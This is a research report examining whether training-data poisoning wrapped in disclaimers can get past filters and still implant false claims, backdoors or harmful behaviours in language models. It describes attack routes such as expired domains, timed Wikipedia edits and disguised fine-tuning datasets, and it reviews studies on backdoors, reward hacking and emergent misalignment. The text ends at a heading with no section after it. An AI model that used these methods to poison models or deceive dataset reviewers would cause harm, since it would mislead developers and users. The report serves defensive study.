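# Data poisoning hidden behind disclaimers: can refuted or forbidden content pass filters and still shape a language model?

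## What is data poisoning, and what could a disclaimer add to it?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text, so an attacker poisons it by adding text meant to change what the model believes or does. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which "an adversary controls part of the training data". *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, uses "poisoning" more broadly for any attack on the training or fine-tuning phase, including tampering with the model itself. This report covers only the narrower sense, poisoning by text.

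A disclaimer is a passage that labels the content of its own document as false, fictional, dangerous or not to be imitated. People usually add one for honest reasons. A poisoner might add one to get a document past the automatic checks on training data, hoping the model will learn the content but not the label. How likely this is to work depends on how developers collect and use text.

### How web text becomes training data

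Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. Pretraining gives the model its grammar and general knowledge, but the model is awkward to use until post-training turns it into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts such as sample conversations. It then continues with methods that reward the answers people prefer, such as reinforcement learning. Companies outside the big laboratories can also download a finished model and fine-tune it again, on their own documents or on a dataset that a stranger has published.

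The training stages differ enormously in size. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data along with its models, describes one full run in *Olmo 3* (2025). Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage used 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, and the one after that used 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model, from a mix with many long documents. Post-training used 45 billion, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Pretraining therefore used about 130 times as much text as post-training, which is more than any team could read.

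So programs choose the text. A crawler follows links and copies pages, though many projects skip this step and start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Another program strips out menus and code and leaves plain text. The text then goes through filters, which are automatic steps that decide whether a document stays in the training data. For Olmo 3, the early filters, aimed at things like spam, repetition and non-English text, shrank the pool by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates reduced it to 9.7 billion. The team then scored each document for quality, dropped the low scorers and repeated the best ones up to seven times. A poisoned page that scored well could therefore appear in the training data several times.

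### Triggers and payloads

Much of the research on poisoning concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, ordinary testing tends to miss them. The trigger can be a string that nobody would type by accident, or it can be ordinary-looking text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted backdoors in small models during pretraining, then put the models through clean post-training as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoors survived, and ordinary-looking text worked better as a trigger than a rare string.

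Poisoning can also work without a trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested attacks with and without one in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 100 billion tokens, with poison making up 0.1% of the text. Three of their attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth used no trigger, only dialogues in which an assistant always preferred one product to its rival or always got a factual comparison wrong, such as which of two rivers is longer. The poisoned models also leaned towards the planted answers on new questions, whoever asked them. This makes the attack easier to detect, because a developer who asks the right question will see the planted answer too.

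The payload is what the poison is supposed to leave behind in the model, and it is separate from the trigger. It can be a false belief, like the wrong river, or a harmful behaviour, such as complying with dangerous requests or running an attacker's command. It can also be hazardous knowledge that is true, such as correct instructions for making something dangerous. There is no settled official term for this last kind of payload. NIST's nearest category is "misuse enablement", where an attacker gets around the restrictions a developer has placed on a model's output. The fit is loose because getting around a restriction only helps if the model already has the knowledge, and here the poison supplies it.

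### Wrapped documents

A wrapped document has a body that presents a false claim or harmful content, and a disclaimer that rejects it. An invented and harmless one might run:

> The Quillmere Bridge opened in May 1931 and fell into the river nine days later, because its builders had mixed the mortar with seawater.
>
> The story above is made up. There has never been a Quillmere Bridge.

A model that learned the whole document would answer a question about the Quillmere Bridge by explaining that the bridge is fictional, while one that learned only the body would date the collapse to May 1931. A model's behavior might also fall between these, so that it answers direct questions by saying the bridge doesn't exist but still mentions the collapse in an answer about mortar.

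The expected effect of a disclaimer depends on the payload. A notice of falsehood contradicts a false claim, so the attack fails if the model learns both. A warning against imitation leaves the harmful example intact and only adds an instruction about what to do with it. A danger notice beside a correct recipe does not contradict the recipe, so a model that learned the whole document would learn both the recipe and that it is dangerous. An attack that uses accurate instructions can therefore succeed even if the model learns the disclaimer, although the disclaimer might still affect whether the model shares the recipe.

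Wrapped documents are also an ordinary part of the web. Fact-checks repeat a rumour before refuting it, and a guide to avoiding fraud has to describe the fraud. A filter that removed all wrapped documents would remove much of the text that corrects errors. If models do learn the body without the disclaimer, honest fact-checks would do some of the same damage without an attacker.

### From a web page to a user's screen

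For a poisoner who starts from the open web, the attack works only if a whole chain of conditions holds:

1. The attacker publishes the text on a page that crawlers visit.
2. The crawler copies the page, and the text survives the conversion to plain text.
3. The filters keep the document.
4. Training teaches the model the body and not the disclaimer.
5. The effect survives post-training.
6. Users run into it, by asking about the subject or by supplying the trigger.

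Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, calculate the inclusion probability, which is the chance that text planted on the web ends up in the final training data. They multiply the chances that an outsider can place text on a page, that crawling and extraction preserve it, and that the filters then keep it. If any one of these is near zero, the attack will probably fail. Automated advertising, for instance, also puts outsiders' words on other people's pages, but the adverts load only after the page does, so a crawler that saves the raw page, as Common Crawl's does, gets an empty slot.

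The later steps can fail too. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers did not make models less safe than clean ones. The researchers traced this to the step before safety training, since the models had never properly learned the behaviour at that dose. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, by contrast, models did learn a planted preference for one brand over another during pretraining, but clean fine-tuning afterwards removed much of it, especially in the larger models.

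A disclaimer may help the attack at the third link by getting the document past a filter, but hinder it at the fourth by teaching the model that the body is false. It could conceivably also help at the first link, if a forum moderator leaves up a rumour that comes with a correction. Its effect at the fifth link is hard to predict from first principles.

### Two attackers

The first attacker can only publish on the web. Graf and colleagues assume an ordinary internet user who cannot see or change the training pipeline and does not know which pages a crawler will take, but who can run the filtering tools that open projects release. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and suggested that one reason was that earlier research had not addressed how an attacker would get poisoned data into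 one. They described two ways to do it. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy addresses whose registration has lapsed; in 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large image collections. Other datasets are periodic snapshots of sites like Wikipedia, and an attacker who knows the schedule can make an edit just before the snapshot, before a moderator has time to undo it.

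People have since tried poisoning openly, though no attempt is known to have worked. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on a campaign that asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI companies' crawlers. By August, a Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). The article also credits such groups with getting the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into a search engine's AI summary. Search summaries can draw on pages fetched when the user searches, so this is weak evidence that anything reached a model through training.

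The second attacker supplies a fine-tuning dataset, and might upload it for anyone to use or contribute to a collection that many people write together. This attacker can replace the first three links with one, because somebody only has to choose the dataset. The poison also arrives late, so there is less training after it to weaken its effect. Researchers disagree about which attacker has the easier job. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes fine-tuning as the more widely studied and arguably the more accessible target. Zhang and colleagues grant that access to post-training data allows stronger attacks, but they consider it less practical because companies often check that data by hand, which nobody can do for a pretraining corpus. Both can be right about different victims, since a leading laboratory guards its post-training data closely, while a small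 firm that downloads a free dataset may barely look at it.

The second attacker can use a disclaimer to mislead people who inspect the dataset. Someone skimming it could mistake a document with a disclaimer for teaching material, perhaps for a model meant to recognise misinformation.

### What the disclaimer has to be worth

An attacker can poison a model without disclaimers, so the useful question is how much adding one to the same poison helps the attacker.

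If the effect requires *n* documents in the training data, and each published document has probability *p* of being included, an attacker who publishes on the web has to publish about *n*/*p* documents. Graf and colleagues estimate the size of an attack this way. A disclaimer may raise *p*, because the filters keep more documents. It probably also raises *n*, at least for false claims, because each document now carries evidence against the claim. The disclaimer helps the attacker only if it raises *p* by a larger factor than *n*. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a disclaimer raises the share of documents the filters keep from 50% to 75%, but the model needs twice as many documents. The attacker then has to publish a third more than without the disclaimer.

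The most a disclaimer can add also depends on how much poison filters already let through without one. If they keep half, a disclaimer can at best double the amount that survives. Zhang and colleagues expect their poison about products and rivers to get past most filters without a disclaimer, because it is plain English with none of the usual marks of junk, though they did not test this. If they are right, a disclaimer would add almost nothing to a bland false claim. It could add far more where filters catch most of the poison that has no disclaimer, which is more likely for openly toxic text. The case for taking disclaimers seriously is therefore stronger for harmful behaviours, and perhaps for hazardous know-how, than for false beliefs.

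*n* can be small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic, which took part in that work, argues that attackers are limited mainly by whether they can get their text into the training data, rather than by the exact number of examples they can insert. *p* therefore matters more than *n*, and a trick that raised it would be useful to an attacker. But an attacker who already controls a page that is certain to be included doesn't need the trick and, as Anthropic points out, could just make the page longer.

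All of these experiments used plain poison, with no disclaimer attached. To compare plain poison with wrapped documents, we would first need to know *n* for the wrapped ones. If a model learned the disclaimer as reliably as the claim, no number of copies would make it believe in the Quillmere Bridge.

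## Do models come to believe claims that their training documents call false?

In fine-tuning experiments, language models usually come to believe claims that their training documents call false. After training on thousands of documents that assert a false claim, each with a disclaimer, a model mostly answers as though the claim were true. Mayne and colleagues named this effect Negation Neglect in May 2026, but none of the results below come from their study. The effect has exceptions, and the experiments differ from pretraining in ways that could matter a great deal.

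### How researchers measure belief

Researchers say that a model believes a claim when it behaves as though the claim were true, since they can't look up its beliefs directly. They use several tests because any one of them can mislead. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used an unusually wide range of tests. One false claim in the study was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

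The simplest test is a direct question, such as what temperature to set the oven to. A second language model reads the answer and judges whether it fits the false claim or the truth. The question can also be multiple choice, or it can set a full description of the false version beside the true one and ask which is more likely. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, compare probabilities instead. For a question with one true and one false answer, they calculate

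log *p*(true answer | question) − log *p*(false answer | question)

A negative result means the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. This measure works for facts with a known right answer, but it works poorly for wrapped documents. If a model has learned that the Quillmere Bridge is fictional, for example, there is no correct date for its collapse to compare with the false one.

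A model can repeat a claim without using it, so researchers also set tasks in which the claim matters but the prompt doesn't mention it. Slocum and colleagues asked models for code to run a smart oven, and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for misalignment, reports in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that models often recall an implanted claim when asked directly but don't use it during a task. Conversely, in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), a correct answer to the factual question did not guarantee a correct decision.

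A third approach is to challenge the model, to see whether it is only pretending to believe the claim. Slocum and colleagues told the model that its recent fine-tuning had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Direct questions alone would not have been enough, because an unmodified model scored well on them when it was given the false story and told to pretend it was true. Its score dropped once the researchers also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning.

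A probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the model's activations (the numbers the network computes while processing the statement) rather than from the model's answers. Researchers train the probe on ordinary true and false statements and then apply it to the implanted claim. If the probe classifies the claim as true, the model represents the claim much as it represents ordinary true statements.

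Probes can mislead as well. In *Represented but misread* (2026), a probe trained on simple statements about cities and countries labelled true negated statements as false, and false ones as true, in two models that had only been pretrained. The probe had learned to detect whether the city and country matched, regardless of the negation. Fine-tuning can also make probe results harder to interpret. *What happens when you train models on false facts* found that training on false facts made true and false statements harder to separate in general.

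### Implanting a claim without a disclaimer

The usual way to implant a false claim is synthetic document fine-tuning, or training a model on many generated documents that all imply the claim. Slocum and colleagues mostly used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, and implanted one claim at a time. For each claim, they started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model used this description to generate 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web texts to make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

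They tested 24 false claims in four classes:

- events after the model's training data ends, which nothing in the data contradicts, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
- earlier events that could have happened but didn't, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022;
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
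- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law (it follows an inverse square law).

When the documents carried no disclaimers, the training worked well for all but the egregious claims. The models used the implanted claims in tasks and estimates and mostly maintained them when challenged, sometimes citing details from the documents. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, maintained its implanted claims through as many as 1,200 tokens of reasoning and rarely reversed its position partway through. Belief in the egregious claims was less consistent. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text.

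Standard probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These linear probes caught most of the false claims, but they can fail to distinguish plausible falsehoods from knowledge. They missed every false claim about events after the end of the training data, and three of the five about earlier events.

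Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a compatible result using a different internal measure. They fine-tuned 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. They then translated activations from the middle of the network into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. A model showed these signs of rejection for other false claims, but not for the one in its own training documents.

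Instilling these beliefs took a lot of text. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, belief was high for the subtle falsehoods and the earlier events, at least on the easier tests, while belief in the egregious claims kept rising with more documents.

The researchers also rewrote the documents to test which features mattered. Stating the claim directly and keeping the details consistent with the false story both substantially increased the models' belief in it, while realism mattered much less. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, invented ones or none at all made no difference, so the source of the claim did not seem to matter.

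### Adding the disclaimer

Slocum and colleagues then put disclaimers at the top of every document. In the generic version, they wrote that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. In a longer version, they also summarized the false story and listed which parts were false. They also tried making the label more conspicuous, in one version by calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

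The disclaimers reduced the model's belief in the egregious claims, but even long or conspicuous ones had little or no effect on its belief in the other classes of claim. But when the researchers showed the model one of these documents and asked whether it was trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimer and recognised the document as false.

Moving the disclaimer into a conversation didn't help much either. The researchers generated chats in which an assistant repeated the false claim, and put the disclaimer in either the user's question or the assistant's answer. Again, this reduced belief only in the egregious claims. In another test, they trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining synthetic document fine-tuning before using the technique on it, but knowing about the technique didn't protect the model.

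Disclaimers therefore seem to weaken poisoning least when the claims are plausible. But if Zhang and colleagues are right that bland falsehoods mostly get past filters anyway, those are also the claims for which a poisoner least needs a disclaimer.

### When the model has to pretend

One kind of label did prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on chats that each opened with a system prompt, the standing instruction a developer gives a model before the user's first message. The prompt described the story, said it was false, and told the model to pretend to the user that it was true. When the researchers later questioned the model without that prompt, it did not believe claims from any of the classes.

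Both the instruction to pretend and the chat format seem to have mattered. A label in a chat without the instruction lowered belief only in egregious claims. When the instruction appeared at the top of an ordinary document, it prevented belief in egregious claims. It weakened belief in other claims on the most demanding test but did not always prevent it.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, report a similar result from fine-tuning models to play characters whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus. The models' statements changed, but truth probes showed little change in what the models represented as true. Training a model to voice a false claim evidently doesn't have to make it believe the claim, as long as the training presents the claim as part of a performance.

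A poisoner can easily avoid this exception. Whoever writes a wrapped document also chooses its disclaimer, and a web page in a pretraining corpus doesn't come with a system prompt.

### Does a disclaimer slow the learning down?

A disclaimer could still raise *n*, the number of documents an attack needs, even if it doesn't change the final result. Slocum and colleagues' standard run used 40,000 documents, when 10,000 were already enough for many of the plausible claims on the easier tests. If a disclaimer cancelled three-quarters of each document's influence, the run would still contain the equivalent of 10,000 plain documents. Results on those tests would barely change, even though *n* had quadrupled. This would also fit the pattern in the results, because egregious claims need more documents to begin with, so the run has fewer to spare.

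There is some evidence against a large hidden effect of this kind. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents with disclaimers at the beginning and end, and on the same documents without them. This comparison served as a baseline for a method that edits the training updates.

Penman used four sets of claims. One covered the claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another covered an invented dentist in Portland. Each of these two sets had about 10,000 documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Penman took the documents from Mayne and colleagues but did the training and scoring independently. The other two sets covered 24 invented novelists and 50 invented things from different fields. For each novelist or thing, Penman ran a separate, very short fine-tune on one paragraph and five paraphrases of it.

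A language model judged the answers. An answer "resisted" the claim if it was coherent and treated the content as false. Inventing opening hours for the dentist's practice counted as accepting the claim, even if the answer never said that the dentist existed. The shares of answers that resisted were:

| Claims | Trained with disclaimers | Trained without disclaimers |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.07 |
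| Dentist | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.30 ± 0.20 |
| Novelists | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Mixed | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.02 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. Disclaimers didn't help much in any of the four sets. They made no difference for Sheeran or the novelists, raised resistance slightly in the mixed set, and lowered it for the dentist. The dentist result is not enough to conclude that disclaimers backfire, because the result without them is very uncertain and no other set shows a similar effect.

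The scores during training are better evidence about *n* than the final scores. In the Sheeran and dentist runs, Penman questioned the model every five training steps. With or without disclaimers, the model started out neutral and moved towards belief as the documents accumulated, and the disclaimers did little to slow this. If they had quadrupled the number of documents needed, the curves with and without disclaimers should have looked quite different. So *n* is probably not many times higher for wrapped documents than for plain ones, at least for these claims and this small model. The short runs on novelists support the same conclusion, though they used a learning rate ten times higher, which gives each document more influence.

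Penman's result for Sheeran is in slight tension with the earlier finding that disclaimers help against egregious claims, because a pop star is very unlikely to win an Olympic sprint. But such a win would break no law of nature, so Slocum and colleagues might have classed it as an event that could have happened. The two studies also used different models, and neither tested enough claims to show exactly how implausible a claim must be for disclaimers to work.

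### Denials that had more effect

Other wordings may do better. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, an informal research note from 2026, describes training on about 20,000 documents, each saying that the model Qwen3 believes some claim even though it is false. One such claim was that lipoic acid plays no part in a certain enzyme reaction. The researchers then asked 16 questions under several different system prompts, half about what Qwen3 believes and half about the claim itself.

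The model learned what the documents said about Qwen3 under every prompt. It usually adopted the false claim itself to a moderate degree when the prompt identified it as Qwen, and much less when the prompt called it Claude or there was no prompt. So the training taught the model that the claim was false, but the model still sometimes gave the false answer when answering as Qwen. It adopted claims less strongly when they could hurt the user. The results varied between claims, and the model adopted the popular myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as much under the Claude prompt as under the Qwen prompts.

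This is only partly reassuring, because real assistants often run with a system prompt that names them, so Qwen's users might still get the false answer. But the documents conveyed the denial far better than Penman's disclaimers did, perhaps because a reader could not follow the story without it, whereas a label at the top of a page is much easier to separate from the text below.

One forum user's informal fine-tuning tests also suggested that wording matters. A flat statement that the document was false had little effect, while naming a known fiction author as the source, or having a credible expert deny the claim, reduced belief significantly. But the tests covered only one claim. The user later attributed the result largely to differences in phrasing, or to the model learning to disbelieve that one claim, and had trouble reproducing it with general denials. The result is worth following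 up, but it is weak evidence. Slocum and colleagues' finding that changing the people and institutions asserting a claim made no difference also weighs against it, although they didn't vary who denied the claim.

A good fact-check gives the right answer, which most of these disclaimers do not. Churina and colleagues' experiments suggest that giving it could help, though they used no disclaimers. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 well-known facts, and varied the share of statements that were false. When half were false, the models gave the false answer 27 to 33% of the time. When at least 90% were false, they did so more than 55% of the time. True statements therefore competed with false ones, as expected if the model learns whichever answer it sees more often. A disclaimer that only calls the bridge fictional gives the model no other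 date to learn. None of the tests above compared a bare denial with one that also supplied the correct fact. We would learn more about ordinary fact-checks from that comparison than from testing another bare label.

### How deep the belief goes

Even a model that passes every test for an implanted belief may not hold it firmly. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, meaning gaming a test instead of doing the task, as acceptable and even useful. The model then approved of reward hacking in direct questions, related tasks and debates. The researchers hoped this belief would keep the model from becoming broadly misaligned when they used reinforcement learning to teach it to reward hack. It became misaligned anyway, and more so than a model that had never seen the documents. Stating the same idea in the prompt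 during that training did prevent the misalignment.

That belief was about values, and it had to override an association the model already had, so the result may not carry over to claims about bridges and dentists. The result also matters less to a poisoner, because someone who wants a chatbot to give a wrong date only needs that date to appear in its answers, even if the belief doesn't govern what the model learns next.

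This kind of training can also make a model more credulous in general. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false claim lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, including famous fictional ones like Hogwarts. Some of the answers that Penman counted as accepting an invented novelist may therefore reflect a general tendency to treat invented things as real. If so, the disclaimers would still have failed, but the model would not have learned quite what was in the documents.

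### From fine-tuning to pretraining

All the disclaimer tests fine-tuned a model that had already finished its main training, usually on one claim at a time. In Slocum and colleagues' standard mix, half of the documents were about the claim. Those documents contained 20 million tokens, which would be only about one token in 300,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining text. Most of the researchers also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, whereas pretraining changes the whole model.

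These differences could have opposing effects. In pretraining, an invented claim would be a tiny part of the data, and a claim about a real subject would have to compete with accurate text about it. But early in pretraining, a model has less knowledge to help it reject an egregious claim and may not yet understand disclaimers. Disclaimers on the web also vary more than those in the simplest of Slocum and colleagues' tests, where the same sentence opened every document.

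The experiments most closely match the situation of the second attacker, who supplies a fine-tuning dataset. A developer who fine-tunes a model on thousands of wrapped documents about one plausible claim should expect the model to pick up the claim. Assessing the attacker who can only publish on the web would require a pretraining run with the same claims in plain and wrapped documents, at several doses, and nobody seems to have published one.

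## Why would training ignore a warning that the model can read?

In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the model recognised a disclaimer when asked about it but still learned the plausible claims below it. This is probably because training rewards a model for predicting a document's words, and the claims have the same words whether or not a label above them marks them as false. But that doesn't explain why a few labels do stop the model from learning the claims, and researchers haven't settled that question.

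### Reading a document and learning from it

When a wrapped document is in the prompt, the model processes the disclaimer, the story and the user's question together, so the disclaimer can affect the answer directly. After training, only small changes across the model's parameters remain from the document, and the disclaimer affects a later answer only if those changes link it to the story.

Training can fail to make such links even between plain facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. In one test, the sentences about a fictional celebrity always put the name before the description, and the model was given the description and asked for the name. It was almost always right with the dataset in its prompt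 and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The gap was smaller on other tests. It mostly closed when the researchers had a model write inferences from the facts, such as the reversed sentences, and added them to the training data.

Applying a disclaimer also requires inference. The reader has to infer from "this is false" at the top of the page that a date in the fourth paragraph is false, and that conclusion usually isn't written in the document.

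Models can also misjudge claims that they read in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information from different kinds of source. The models favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this. That makes it less surprising that 40,000 documents can outweigh a label during training.

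### What the training loss rewards

As a model trains on a document, it gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly it predicted the tokens that were actually there. For a document that opens with a disclaimer, the loss is

loss = − Σ log *p*(token | disclaimer, earlier tokens)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, given all the text before it, including whatever part of the disclaimer has already appeared. The logarithm is zero if that probability was 1, and becomes more negative as the probability falls. The minus sign turns it into a penalty, and Σ adds up the penalties over all the tokens. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the total.

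Suppose a model is trained on the story of the Quillmere Bridge, which follows a disclaimer. After "opened in May", the model has to predict "1931", which we can treat as one token. The loss on that token is 6.9 if the model gives it a probability of 0.001, but only 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. The disclaimer is available to the model but doesn't help it predict the year, because an invented bridge can open in 1931 as easily as a real one, so the model has to learn the date to lower the loss.

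The body supplies 500 of the 560 terms in the sum, or 89%. None of them rewards the model for denying the story when the disclaimer is absent, because the disclaimer is always present in this document. The other 60 terms reward the model for predicting the disclaimer itself. If the same disclaimer opens every document, the model will soon predict it almost perfectly, so those 60 terms will shrink towards zero and almost everything left to learn will be in the body. Developers can also leave an opening passage out of the loss, in which case the body supplies the whole loss.

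A disclaimer at the end has even less effect on how the model learns the body. The model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so the 500 body terms are the same as they would be without the disclaimer. A closing sentence such as "There has never been a Quillmere Bridge" can still teach the model something, since the model has to predict those words too, but it is much shorter than the story.

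### Two ways to fit the same documents

The loss doesn't reward the model for believing the story without the disclaimer either. At least two solutions fit the wrapped documents equally well:

| What the model sees | Solution tied to the disclaimer | General solution |
|---|---|---|
| The disclaimer and the start of the story | Predicts "1931" | Predicts "1931" |
| A user's question about the bridge, with no disclaimer | Doesn't give the date | Answers "1931" |

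Only the first row occurs in the training data, so the solutions have the same training loss. The model learns whichever one is easier to reach through training.

*Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a similar situation with facts that appear in different sentence templates. Solutions that work for new combinations of fact and template always minimised the training loss, but the variety of combinations in the data affected whether and how quickly training reached one. Variety seems to matter for false claims too. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. More varied documents made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions, but made it much more likely to use the claim in tasks and estimates. A claim that appears in news reports, textbooks and memos is probably easier to learn as a fact about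 the world than as a separate feature of each kind of text.

Similarly, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misaligned much more broadly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a narrower solution. They found no strong run that was better aligned overall at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that the general solution may often be easier to find, although the study didn't test disclaimers.

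Training can also teach a model behavior that depends on a cue in the text. Besides mixing in ordinary web text, Slocum and colleagues put a short, meaningless tag before every document about a claim, but did not train the model to predict the tag. The model then brought up the claim even less often in unrelated conversations, but the tag didn't strongly affect its belief in the claim when they asked about it. The loss argument explains both results. Training on the ordinary texts, which had no tag, rewarded the model for not mentioning the claim when the tag was absent, but nothing rewarded it for denying the claim.

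Some prompts do make what a model learns depend on the prompt being present. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) trained models to show traits such as writing in French or being playful. In one set-up, putting the same irrelevant sentence before every training message suppressed some traits when the sentence was later removed. In another, irrelevant sentences made the traits spread more widely. When the training prompt was about one of the traits, rewording it in thousands of ways undid much of the suppression, though how much varied by set-up. If the same holds for claims, the varied disclaimers on the web should protect even less than a fixed one.

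A prompt may also work by making the text that follows easier to predict, which leaves less for the parameters to learn. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on malicious answers. Asking for malice in the prompt, a method called inoculation prompting, lowered the average loss per token before training from 3.70 to 3.36 and substantially protected the model from learning malice. Neutral prompts didn't lower the loss and gave almost no protection. But another method in the same study protected the model even at settings that raised the loss, so lowering the loss can't be the only way to prevent learning.

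Telling a model to pretend that a story was true makes the assistant's answers easier to predict, which could explain why the instruction prevented belief. But disclaimers that summarised the false story should also have made the body of the document easier to predict, and they didn't prevent belief in plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that an instruction to pretend makes the model learn the story as part of a role, separate from its normal truthful character, but they did not test this directly.

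### Learning which source to trust

Models can learn to absorb less from a source that was less reliable in earlier training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, in two stages. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Some training texts were questions and answers about an alias, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). Others were definitions that linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with one of two random six-character tags.

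In the first stage, definitions with one tag always named the person who fitted the answers elsewhere in the data, while definitions with the other tag always named the wrong person. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with both tags but no questions. They then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag, even though the tags had meant nothing before the first stage. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs.

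The effect depended on the tag being informative, and it disappeared when each tag was right half the time in the first stage. It also grew with model size and became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters.

The first stage seems to have changed what the model learned from each new definition. The researchers compared gradients, which show how training on a piece of text would move the model's parameters. A new definition's gradient was closer to the gradient of the matching answers when the definition had the reliable tag, so learning the definition also moved the model towards the right answers. In the standard set-up, the researchers could not identify which tag an alias had come with by probing the model's activations, so the tag probably had its effect during training and the model wasn't recalling it when it answered. A disclaimer that worked this way would make the model learn less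 from the body.

Two other results make this less reassuring. Even in the first stage, the model did slightly worse on aliases with a wrong definition than on aliases with no definition, so it absorbed some of the false information even as the data contradicted it. And when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on aliases whose definitions had a tag it had never seen than on those whose definitions had the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, and it did not happen when they combined the two stages into one. The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat two sources differently, but not that it gives extra trust to a source that has proved reliable.

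Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a small test that is closer to a disclaimer. They skipped the first stage and replaced the tags with the words "is" and "is not". The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked for the name directly, but not when asked about the person's life, such as the country they lived in. So a plain denial had some effect on the claim itself, but no measured effect on questions about what would follow from it.

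This helps explain why it made no difference whether Slocum and colleagues attributed false claims to famous institutions or invented ones. Nothing in their fine-tuning data showed that one kind of source was more accurate than the other. Pretraining may have taught the model something about real institutions, but if so, it had no visible effect on what the model learned from fine-tuning.

### Disclaimers that did block learning

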